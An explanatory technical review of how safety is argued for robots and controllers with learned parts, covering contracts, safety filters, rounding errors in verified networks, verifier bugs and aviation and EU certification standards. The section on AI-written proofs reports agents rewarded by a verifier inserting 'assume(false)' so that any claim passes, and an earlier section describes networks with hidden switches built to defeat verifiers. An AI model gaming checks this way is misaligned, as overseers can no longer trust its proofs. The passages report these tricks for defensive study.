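The proofs about wrappers and the error bounds for cameras each cover a single part. A working robot links several parts in a chain, and the guarantee for one part often depends on what another does. Engineers combine such guarantees by *assume-guarantee reasoning*. They give each part a *contract*, which states that if an assumption A about the part's inputs and surroundings holds, then a guarantee G about its behaviour also holds. They can use G in the argument for the whole system only if the other parts or the surroundings make A true.

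### A chain with one unproved link

Suppose the cart from the second section gets a camera and a learned policy that proposes accelerations. Its contracts might look like this:

| Part | Assumes | Guarantees | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera and perception network | Conditions like those in the calibration data | Distance reading within 0.05 m of the truth | Measured errors |
| Learned policy | Nothing | Nothing | None |
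| Wrapper | Readings within 0.05 m, brakes as below, a recoverable starting state | Every command it passes on keeps the cart in a recoverable state | Proof |
| Motors and brakes | Dry floor, regular maintenance | Braking at 2 m/s² or more, without delay | Measurements |

The learned policy has no proof, but the safety argument still holds because no other part of the system assumes anything about the policy. The wrapper does rely on the perception network, which is also a trained model, so the proof is only as reliable as the measurements of that network's errors.

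The guarantee and the assumption also have to mean the same thing. Suppose the perception guarantee concerns the distance from the camera to the wall, the wrapper assumes the distance from the front bumper, and the camera sits 0.2 m behind the bumper. Each contract is correct under its own definition of distance, but the wall is 0.2 m closer to the bumper than the wrapper calculates. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) warns that contracts are not enough if the interfaces between parts do not preserve this meaning.

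Circular assumptions are harder to spot. Suppose a robot's software corrects the camera's reading to match the laser scanner's, and the laser scanner's to match the camera's. Each reading is then accurate if the other is, but both can be a metre off. The same can happen with contracts like those in *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (2025), under which a component may assume A and must guarantee G, both at every time step. If a second component assumes G and guarantees A, the two contracts alone prove neither A nor G, because both contracts are also satisfied when A and G both fail.

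Guarantees can safely depend on each other if each depends only on what happened earlier. Suppose the camera is accurate only below 2 m/s, because images blur at higher speeds, and the wrapper can keep the cart below 2 m/s only if the camera is accurate. The cart starts at rest, so the first reading is accurate. The wrapper then keeps the cart below 2 m/s until the next reading, so that reading is also accurate, and the same reasoning applies to every later reading. The argument fails if someone switches the system on while the cart is rolling down a ramp at 3 m/s.

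### Adding and multiplying probabilities

Suppose that in any hour the camera exceeds its error limit with a probability of 1 in 1,000, the brakes fall short with a probability of 1 in 10,000, and a command bypasses the wrapper with a probability of 1 in 100,000. If none of these things happens and the other assumptions hold, the proof applies. The probability of a crash in that hour is therefore at most

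0.001 + 0.0001 + 0.00001 = 0.00111

This rule, known as *Boole's inequality*, does not require the failures to be independent. Heavy rain might blur the camera's view and wet the floor, so that both assumptions fail in the same hour. Adding the probabilities then counts that hour twice, which can only make the bound too high.

The least reliable part contributes most of the sum. Eliminating the bypass would lower the bound only to 0.0011, whereas making the camera ten times as reliable would lower it to 0.00021. The bound also grows with operating time, reaching 0.111 after 100 hours. After about 900 hours it exceeds 1 and is useless.

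*ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that combines proofs, tests and assumptions. In the main example, a simulated car has to brake before it gets too close to the car ahead. The car uses the median of distance estimates from a radar, a laser and a camera. The radar's manufacturer guarantees its accuracy if the car ahead is wide enough, and the laser's manufacturer guarantees its accuracy if there is no rain or snow. When both guarantees apply, two of the three readings are accurate, so the median is accurate however wrong the camera is. This argument covers 35% of the simulated situations without any testing.

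The program could therefore spend all its testing time on the other 65%. After eight hours, it established that the car keeps its distance with a probability of at least 94.59%, compared with 91.55% without the manufacturers' guarantees. With the guarantees, 15 minutes of testing gave a better bound than eight hours without them. But Vin and colleagues only assume that the brakes work as specified with a probability of at least 99%, so further testing could not raise the bound above 99%. The results apply to the simulator, not to a real road.

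Both results have a confidence level of 99.8%, the product of two levels of 99.9%. Multiplying is valid only if the two pieces of evidence are independent. Adding the two 0.1% chances of error gives almost the same answer and doesn't require independence.

Independence matters much more when one part is a backup for another. Suppose one text filter misses 10% of harmful requests and a second misses 5%. If their misses are independent, both filters miss 0.5% of harmful requests. But suppose 4% of the harmful requests are in a code that neither filter can read. Even if the misses are independent among the remaining requests, both filters miss about 4.1% of the total, eight times as many. Without knowing how the misses are related, an engineer can guarantee only that both filters miss at most 5%, the better filter's miss rate. The engineer can avoid assuming independence by running both filters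 on the same requests and counting the ones both miss, but attackers may send requests unlike those in the test.

### When two correct filters conflict

A delivery robot is entering a forklift lane in a warehouse, and a person is standing just beyond the lane. One filter limits the robot's speed near people and currently requires less than 0.4 m/s. Another must get the robot out of the lane before a forklift arrives in 2.5 seconds. The robot has 1.5 m left to cross, so this filter requires more than 0.6 m/s. Each requirement is correct for its own hazard, but no speed satisfies both.

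If the filters run one after the other, the second undoes the first's correction. A compromise of 0.5 m/s breaks both rules, and a barrier filter that imposes both conditions at once finds no solution. Each filter's proof assumes that the robot can take the action that is safe under that filter's rule, and the other filter violates this assumption.

A joint filter prevents the conflict. At just under 0.4 m/s the robot needs slightly more than 3.75 seconds to cross, so the filter lets it enter only if the forklift will take longer than that to arrive. Otherwise the robot waits at the edge. If the robot enters too late, its state is in the winning region for each rule separately but not for both together, so engineers have to compute the winning region for the combined rule.

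For some barrier conditions, a proof can rule out conflicts in advance. *Compatibility of Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (Cohen, Lavretsky and Ames, 2025) defines conditions as *compatible* in a given state if at least one command satisfies them all. The paper covers machines with upper and lower limits on each of several quantities, such as a drone's position and height. The conditions are always compatible if each upper limit is above its lower limit and the controls can influence each quantity separately.

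For example, suppose a robot controls its own velocity on a one-metre track. If its position is x and the gain is 1, the barrier conditions require a velocity between −x and 1 − x, which always leaves a range 1 m/s wide. The two speed rules in the forklift lane fail the test because the upper limit of 0.4 is below the lower limit of 0.6. The theorem does not account for the limited strength of real motors, so compatible conditions can still require a command the machine cannot carry out.

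Cinun and Hu (2026), in *SAFTER*, instead combine many conditions into one. Their four-legged robot measures the distance to obstacles in 120 directions. At each step, the filter predicts what would happen if the robot began to stop, and checks every direction at 20 future moments. This produces 2,400 conditions, and the filter adds more for the present state, the end of the stopping manoeuvre and the limits on commands. It combines all the safety margins c₁, c₂ and so on into a single number:

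m = −(1/κ) ln(e^(−κc₁) + e^(−κc₂) + …)

The number m is never greater than the smallest margin, so if m is at least 0, every condition holds. The filter then needs only one barrier condition, and a formula gives the nearest allowed command. This took 2.5 milliseconds, compared with 30.5 for an optimisation with all the conditions. However, the filter is somewhat more cautious than necessary, because m can be below the smallest margin, for example by up to 0.08 with 2,400 conditions and κ = 100.

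### How corrections confuse a learned policy

A wrapper can also make the learned component worse at its task, much as LeanGuard's refusals caused software agents to complete fewer tasks. In *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025) measured this effect on *diffusion policies*, networks that learn from human demonstrations and generate a short sequence of movements by gradually refining random noise. They compared a barrier filter with their own wrapper, PACS, which slows or stops the arm but never moves it off its intended path.

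PACS turns each sequence of movements into a smooth trajectory and checks it the same way SARA shield does. The policy receives camera images and joint angles but no speeds, so its inputs are nearly the same whether the arm is moving slowly or quickly.

In simulation, the arm had to lift a block, move a can and fit a square part while a ball moved around the table.

| Controller | Lift | Can | Square | Average success |
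|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection, original control method | 100% | 99% | 74% | 91% |
| No protection, PACS's control method | 92% | 83% | 34% | 70% |
| Barrier filter | 11% | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| PACS, stopping before contact | 97% | 80% | 30% | 69% |
| PACS, allowing gentle contact | 93% | 85% | 38% | 72% |

The original method controls the position of the arm's hand, whereas PACS controls the arm's joints and has to convert the movements. Römer and colleagues attribute the drop from 91% to about 70% mainly to small inaccuracies in that conversion. Braking did not cause the drop, since success was also 70% when PACS converted the movements but never braked. The barrier filter also used joint control, so the fairest comparison for its 4% is 70%.

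The barrier filter does badly because it pushes the arm sideways, away from the ball and into positions that the demonstrations did not cover, so the policy's next proposals are often poor. In a test on a real arm, the robot sorted red blocks while a person picked up green ones. It succeeded in 43% of 30 runs with the barrier filter and 80% with PACS. Without protection it succeeded in 77%, but it broke the safety rule in every run.

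### Training a policy to work with its filter

PACS can only wait when an obstacle blocks the intended path, so it cannot finish the task if the obstacle stays there. In *Intervention-Robust VLA*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) therefore keep a barrier filter, which can steer around the obstacle, and instead change the model's training demonstrations. They tested the vision-language-action model π0.5 on a real arm with an obstacle always in the direct path. They trained each version on the same number of demonstrations and ran it 20 times on each task.

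| Demonstrations | Filter | Runs without a collision | Sponge put in basket safely | Drawer closed safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct paths | Off | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Direct paths | On | 100% | 5% | 5% |
| Varied paths, nothing in the way | On | 100% | 65% | 75% |
| Several ways around an obstacle | On | 100% | 75% | 90% |

The varied paths taught the policy to continue from places to which the filter might push it, even though the demonstrators had no obstacle to avoid. The filter was still necessary. Without it, the policy trained on varied paths avoided collisions in 80% of sponge runs, but only 50% when the obstacles were unfamiliar. For the policy trained on ways around obstacles, the rates were 65% and 35%.

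A policy that learns by trial and error can train with the filter on. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) recommends using the same filter in training and deployment, so that the policy learns to avoid unnecessary corrections. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (*FAITH*, October 2026) explain why this need not reduce performance. If a filter blocks only actions that would make safety impossible, the best policy with the filter can score as well as the best safe policy without it.

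Their own filter is a trained network, so it has no formal guarantee, but practising with it improved a policy's score in a simulated driving task to 19.20, compared with 8.96 for a policy that had practised without it. When no safe action exists, the filter still chooses an action, roughly the one with the least predicted harm. With the filter, a simulated humanoid robot pushed towards a protected area stayed out of it in 85% of trials, sometimes by deliberately falling the other way, compared with 22% without the filter.

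Cinun and Hu's four-legged robot also trained with its filter on. On simulated courses like those in training, it succeeded in 99.7% of runs with the filter and 95.1% without it, so the policy had learned much of the safe behaviour itself. On the least familiar courses, success with the filter fell to 61.4%, and the remaining runs ended in collisions or falls. The safety theorem applies to a simplified model with continuous corrections, so it does not rule out these failures for the robot.

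The training program also has to account for how the filter changes commands. When Cinun and Hu trained the policy as if every change in its proposal would pass through the filter unaltered, success on those least familiar courses fell to 6.2%.

Such training can also teach a policy to operate at the limits of what the filter allows. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, the highest rewards lay outside the safe region, and the policy learned to travel along the region's boundary. That is the best strategy if the filter is correct, but it leaves no safety margin if the brakes are weaker or the sensors less accurate than the filter assumes.

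### Safety and finishing the task

A robot that never moves can satisfy every rule against collisions. Computer scientists distinguish *safety properties*, which require that nothing bad ever happens, from *liveness properties*, which require that something good eventually happens. A wrapper can enforce a safety property by blocking any step that would violate it, but blocking steps cannot finish a task. The cart's safety argument does not depend on a guarantee about the learned policy, but without one there is no proof that the cart will finish its task.

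Vin and colleagues show what is needed to guarantee progress. Their simulated drone must never fly too close to a wall or the floor, but must move closer whenever it is too far away. Proving that it moves closer requires a limit on how far its actual movement can differ from its commands, as well as proofs about the programs that choose those commands. Combining these proofs with eight hours of tests gave a probability of at least 99.81% that the drone meets both requirements. A learned policy has no such proof, so evidence that it finishes its tasks has to come from tests.

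Although filters can reduce task success, Wilkinson and colleagues found that their whole-arm filter improved it on some tasks by preventing collisions that would have ended the attempt. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) reports that a filter protecting the gripper, wrist and forearm reduced the share of simulated runs with collisions from 65.6% to 27.3%. The share of runs that finished the task without a collision rose from 29.4% to 50.4%.

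A safe action can still leave the policy unable to finish its task, which Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) call a *safe dead end* in *A Safe Action Is Not Enough*. Their method usually leaves the policy's choices unchanged. But when the policy repeats a move that has just failed, for example, the method compares up to 12 alternatives by how likely the policy is to choose them, how safe they look now and how likely they seem to lead to progress, given recent events. The method has no formal guarantee. In six simulated settings, it reduced a measure of harm by 1.9% to 57.5%, while task success stayed within 2.5 percentage points of the original policy's.

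A simpler method based only on the policy's preferences and immediate safety reduced harm more, but success fell by 3.5 to 20.3 percentage points. On one set of tasks that involved finding and fetching objects, it cut harm by 80%, but success fell from 49% to 31% and the average run became 28% shorter. Some of the reduction in harm may be due to runs ending early.

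## From a proof to a certified product

The proofs in the earlier sections are about mathematical functions and equations of motion. A robot or aircraft runs a compiled program on a particular processor, and a correct proof can fail to describe that program. Engineers have to find and fix any mismatch between the two before a regulator can count the proof as evidence.

### Rounding in the deployed network

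Most network verifiers assume that the network calculates with real numbers. Deployed networks use *floating-point* numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits, about seven in the common 32-bit format. Near one million, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are 0.0625 apart, so adding 0.03 to 1,000,000 and then subtracting 1,000,000 gives 0.

*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) showed that such errors can invalidate a verifier's guarantees. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) tested whether a certifier that is itself formally verified avoids the problem. The certifier uses a *Lipschitz constant* L, a limit on how fast the winning class's lead over another class can shrink as the input changes. If the lead is more than L × ε, no change of size ε or less can alter the label. With L = 5 and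 ε = 0.3, the lead must exceed 1.5. The certifier does this calculation in exact fractions, but the network it certifies still rounds its results when it runs.

For three ordinary image classifiers, Murray found false certificates only for changes of about two millionths or less, which are too small to matter. Murray then altered the digit classifier by adding a million to every unit in its last hidden layer and making the output layer subtract the effect. The two changes almost cancel in exact arithmetic, but in 32-bit arithmetic they leave rounding errors about a million times larger than before. The altered network still classified 98.33% of the test digits correctly, and the certifier certified 9,549 of 10,000 images, but at least 24 of those certificates were false. For a classifier of colour photographs, at least 370 certificates, or 7.9%, were false. Ordinary training is unlikely to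 produce such weights, so the main danger is a network from a supplier who might want to deceive the buyer.

The order of additions also matters, because each intermediate sum is rounded. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built a digit classifier with a hidden switch that reacts to the resulting rounding differences. With one software library on a graphics processor, the network classified 98.11% of digits correctly when it processed ten pictures at a time and 0.11% when it processed them singly. None of the verifiers they tested caught every version of the switch. A verifier could catch them all if its own calculation followed the deployed program's exact order, precision and rounding rules.

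One could also verify the program's code directly, including its rounding. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports results for eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 such problems. Without extra models of the mathematical library, ESBMC decided 162 correctly and ran out of time or memory on the rest. CBMC decided 371 correctly but raised 121 false alarms.

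### Adding the error to the safety proof

The alternative is to bound the rounding error and allow for it in the proof. For classifiers, Murray requires the lead to exceed L × ε plus a rounding bound that holds for every input within ε. The check still takes only milliseconds.

A controller's rounding errors also affect how the machine moves. *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels*, by Teuber and colleagues, starts with a robot that is p metres from a wall and chooses a speed once a second. (The units are added here for illustration.) If the robot can only stop or drive forwards, any speed up to p metres per second is safe in exact arithmetic. But a robot that has reached the wall must set its speed to exactly 0, and any upward error causes a collision. Braking earlier doesn't help, because small errors can add up until the robot reaches the wall anyway, so the rule has to let the robot reverse.

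They test a rule for this weakness by modelling a game between the controller and an opponent. The controller picks a command, and the opponent then changes it by up to δ. The rule is robust if the controller always has a command that keeps the system safe whatever the opponent does.

A robust rule can still have a bad controller, so the controller needs its own proof. Theirs sets the speed towards the wall to

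v = 9.5 − 100/(p + 10)

which is −0.5 at the wall, so the robot backs away. They proved it safe when the distance reading and the speed can each be wrong by up to 0.25. The tightest case is at the wall. A reading of 0.25 m gives a command of −0.256, an error of 0.25 raises that to −0.006, and the robot is still just backing away.

A tool called Daisy then writes the controller in *fixed-point* arithmetic, which uses whole numbers with an agreed position for the binary point, so its maximum error is known. A 32-bit version is accurate to about 0.000005 and takes 68 clock cycles. The proof allows an error of up to 0.25, so Daisy could use 17 bits or fewer and cut the time to 30 cycles.

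The same analysis exposed a flaw in the car-following envelope from the section on learned controllers. The envelope relied on the car braking at exactly its maximum rate, but any rounding error could make the braking command slightly weaker. Teuber and colleagues revised the envelope, proved the new one safe, and verified the network with errors of up to 1.0 in its acceleration. This took 9.3 minutes, compared with 2 minutes without errors. The two collision-avoidance networks that had passed in exact arithmetic passed again, though a version with uniform precision needed 42-bit numbers.

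### Bugs in the verifiers

A verifier can also be wrong about the network it was given, even with exact arithmetic. False proofs are hard to notice because usually nobody has a counterexample to check them against. For *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) therefore trained 26 small networks with 206 planted counterexamples that the usual search methods don't find.

Two leading verifiers, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, wrongly reported that they had proved some of the properties that these counterexamples refute. In one mode, α,β-CROWN did so for all ten planted cases in two of the networks. Both verifiers used a software library that mishandled pooling layers, which average a small window of pixels and then slide the window along. The library treated the window as always moving by its own width, but in these networks it didn't. Because the verifiers shared this library, their agreement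 was no evidence that either was right. The library's developers have since fixed the error.

The 2023 version of Marabou, a successor to Reluplex, also gave false proofs, including for nearly all the planted cases in small transformers. In that year's competition it had reported proofs for an entire transformer benchmark. Its developers suspect that its connection to an outside solver is responsible, but the exact cause remains unknown.

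The competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards 10 for a right one. Its earlier rules accepted counterexamples that missed the specification by a small tolerance, so a tool that proved a property and a tool that refuted it could both score. Ladner and colleagues explain that since 2026, a counterexample has to satisfy the specification exactly before it counts against another tool's proof.

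### Checking the proof instead of the prover

A mature verifier is a large program full of optimisations, so verifying it would be close to impossible. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, 2024) instead uses a much simpler program to check the evidence that the verifier Marabou produces with each proof.

The evidence rests on the *Farkas lemma*. If a set of linear constraints has no solution, there are always multipliers that make the constraints add up to a contradiction. Finding the multipliers may take a long search, but checking them takes only multiplication and addition.

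For example, the proof in the third section that y ≤ 1.5 for a small network splits the range of the input s at 1. In the half where s ≤ 1, y equals s. Adding these two constraints gives y ≤ 1, which contradicts the assumption that y > 1.5. The checker repeats this kind of arithmetic for both halves and confirms that they cover the whole range, but it doesn't have to choose where to split.

*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out that Marabou's original checker was written in C++ and used floating-point numbers, so it had the same weaknesses as the verifier. Desmartin and colleagues wrote a new checker in Imandra, a language that also lets programmers prove properties of their programs. The new checker uses exact arithmetic, and they proved that its central use of the Farkas lemma is correct. The whole program, including its handling of case splits,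 has not yet been proved correct, and the extra reliability makes checking slower. *TorchLean* (2026) describes a similar arrangement in Lean, where a small checker examines the bounds that outside verifiers supply.

A small proof checker can still have bugs. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) reports soundness defects in three proof checkers and five solvers, including z3, a logic solver that many verification tools use. Even a perfectly checked proof about exact arithmetic does not solve the rounding problem.

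### Deadlines and compiled code

The motion proofs assume a maximum time between decisions, and a missed check can be as dangerous as the cart's late brakes.

Teuber and colleagues compile their networks for a chip with configurable circuits, so the design software can count the clock cycles exactly. The cruise controller takes 567 cycles, which would be under six microseconds at 100 million cycles a second. On an ordinary computer, the running time also depends on memory and on whatever else is running, so knowing the average speed isn't enough. The engineer needs either a guaranteed upper limit on the running time or a timer that switches control to the fallback if no verdict arrives in time. The timer should be separate from the computer so that it still works if the computer fails.

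Compilation can open another gap, for example when a compiler reorders additions to save time and so changes the rounding. More often, the proof and the program were separate from the start. Murray proved the certification theory in the proof assistant Rocq, but the experiments use an unverified Python certifier. Cedar has a similar gap between its Lean model and its Rust engine. Imandra narrows this gap because its theorems are about the same program that runs. For wrappers, Teuber and colleagues mention VeriPhy, which uses a safety model in differential dynamic logic to generate a protective program around a controller. They consider it most useful when nobody can verify the controller itself.

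### Proofs written by AI

AI can now do much of this work. Philipp's and Murray's papers each have a single author, though the work would once have needed a team. In Philipp's project, AI agents wrote all the code and proofs for a set of programs that check solvers' answers, and no person reviewed either. The checkers then certified all 3,726 solver answers used to verify 20 software packages, three of which were the checkers themselves. Murray also developed the Rocq proofs with AI, but personally audited the definitions, axioms and main theorem statements.

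Agents that are rewarded for passing a verifier may cheat. Philipp cites a model that learned to insert the statement "assume(false)", which makes a verifier accept any conclusion. Philipp's system searches for such shortcuts, blocks agents from editing an approved specification, and has a separate agent repeat every test. In trials with planted defects, the verified checkers stopped every attack, but the tools enforcing the other rules had six gaps, which Philipp then fixed.

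The agents can't settle whether the specification is right. At one stage, a checker whose exit commands had been deliberately swapped still passed verification, although it printed "verified" for every proof it rejected. The theorem covered the checker's decision but not the message it printed. Philipp extended the proof to cover the choice of exit, but the code that prints the message remains on a list of things to trust. The original car-following envelope had a similar problem. Its proof was correct, but no real computer could carry out its braking command exactly, and someone who knew about rounding had to notice that. As proofs become easier to produce, people can attempt more of them, which leaves more such judgements to make.

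### What aviation asks of a wrapper

The standards organisation ASTM (2021) published F3269-21, a runtime assurance standard for aircraft with "complex functions" that nobody can assure by ordinary means. An *input manager* handles incoming data, a *safety monitor* watches the complex function or its effect on the aircraft, and a *switch* can pass control to one or more *recovery functions*. This is the Simplex design with new names. The standard also covers the order and timing of these events.

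The wrapper's components must meet the *design assurance level* that a safety assessment sets. In aviation these levels run from E to A, with A for failures that could be catastrophic. ASTM offers the wrapper as an alternative to assuring the complex function in advance, so the monitor, switch and recovery function could need level A while the learned pilot does not. But if the monitor uses a learned camera model, the wrapper's safety depends on that model's output, and putting the model behind the input manager does not make it easier to assure.

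A published standard does not amount to a regulator's approval. According to the ASTM standard, no accepted formal guidance existed for certifying commercial unmanned aircraft with complex functions when it was written. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) says the goal of an earlier edition was to persuade the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that monitors built to it were sufficient.

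The wrapper's own code has a more established route to certification. DO-178C, the usual standard for airborne software, has a supplement called DO-333 that lets formal analysis replace some tests, provided the applicant justifies the method and its assumptions. If a tool's result replaces a test, the tool may need approval as well, which is a reason to prefer a small proof checker to a large prover.

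### The unfinished standard for learned components

For the learned component itself, the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE are writing a joint standard, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft until mid-September 2025. SAE and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a talk to the FAA in August 2025, gave June 2026 as the committee's target for publication.

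It appears to have missed that date. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), published in June, still lists ED-324 as under development, and no announcement of publication seems to have followed. Applicants therefore have no final text to cite on whether a formal proof about a network can replace testing. The committee also plans a separate report, listed for June 2027, on what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning, which was used to train many of the controllers in the earlier sections.

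The second issue of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) concept paper gives guidance on Level 1 applications, which assist people, and Level 2 applications, in which people and AI work together. EASA asks for *learning assurance*, meaning evidence that the data, the training and the resulting model are adequate, because nobody can trace a network's weights back to written requirements line by line. The agency also oversaw a two-year project by Airbus Protect, LNE and Numalis to find concrete ways to provide this evidence. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that by September 2026 the agency was moving towards separate requirements for different areas of aviation.

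The FAA has been less prescriptive. Its 2024 roadmap for AI safety builds on existing certification rules and industry standards, proceeds in small steps, and distinguishes models that stop learning before deployment from those that keep learning afterwards. The two agencies' approaches overlap in practice because both send liaisons to the joint committee. SAE (2024) reports that the committee has compared EASA's objectives with those in its own draft. Research for certification also starts with the easier cases. A NASA report on the evidence needed for learned aircraft components concentrates on feedforward networks trained on labelled examples and then left unchanged.

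### Machinery in the European Union

Factory robots come under a different law, the EU's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230), which replaces a 2006 directive from 20 January 2027. It requires an independent body to assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure a safety function, even if the manufacturer has followed the relevant standards. When such a system is built into a larger machine, the requirement covers only that system.

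The term "self-evolving" clearly covers a model that keeps learning in the factory. It is less clear whether it covers a model whose weights the manufacturer has frozen, so a cautious manufacturer would ask an assessment body before relying on either reading.

The regulation also requires that control systems with self-evolving behaviour and some autonomy keep the machine within its defined task and movement space. A wrapper with a proved limit on the arm's position directly addresses the movement-space part of that requirement. A learned policy that only proposes movements is arguably not ensuring a safety function if a conventional laser scanner detects people and a conventional program stops the arm. A learned camera network that supplies people's positions to SARA shield would be ensuring one, and the evidence for that network is only statistical.
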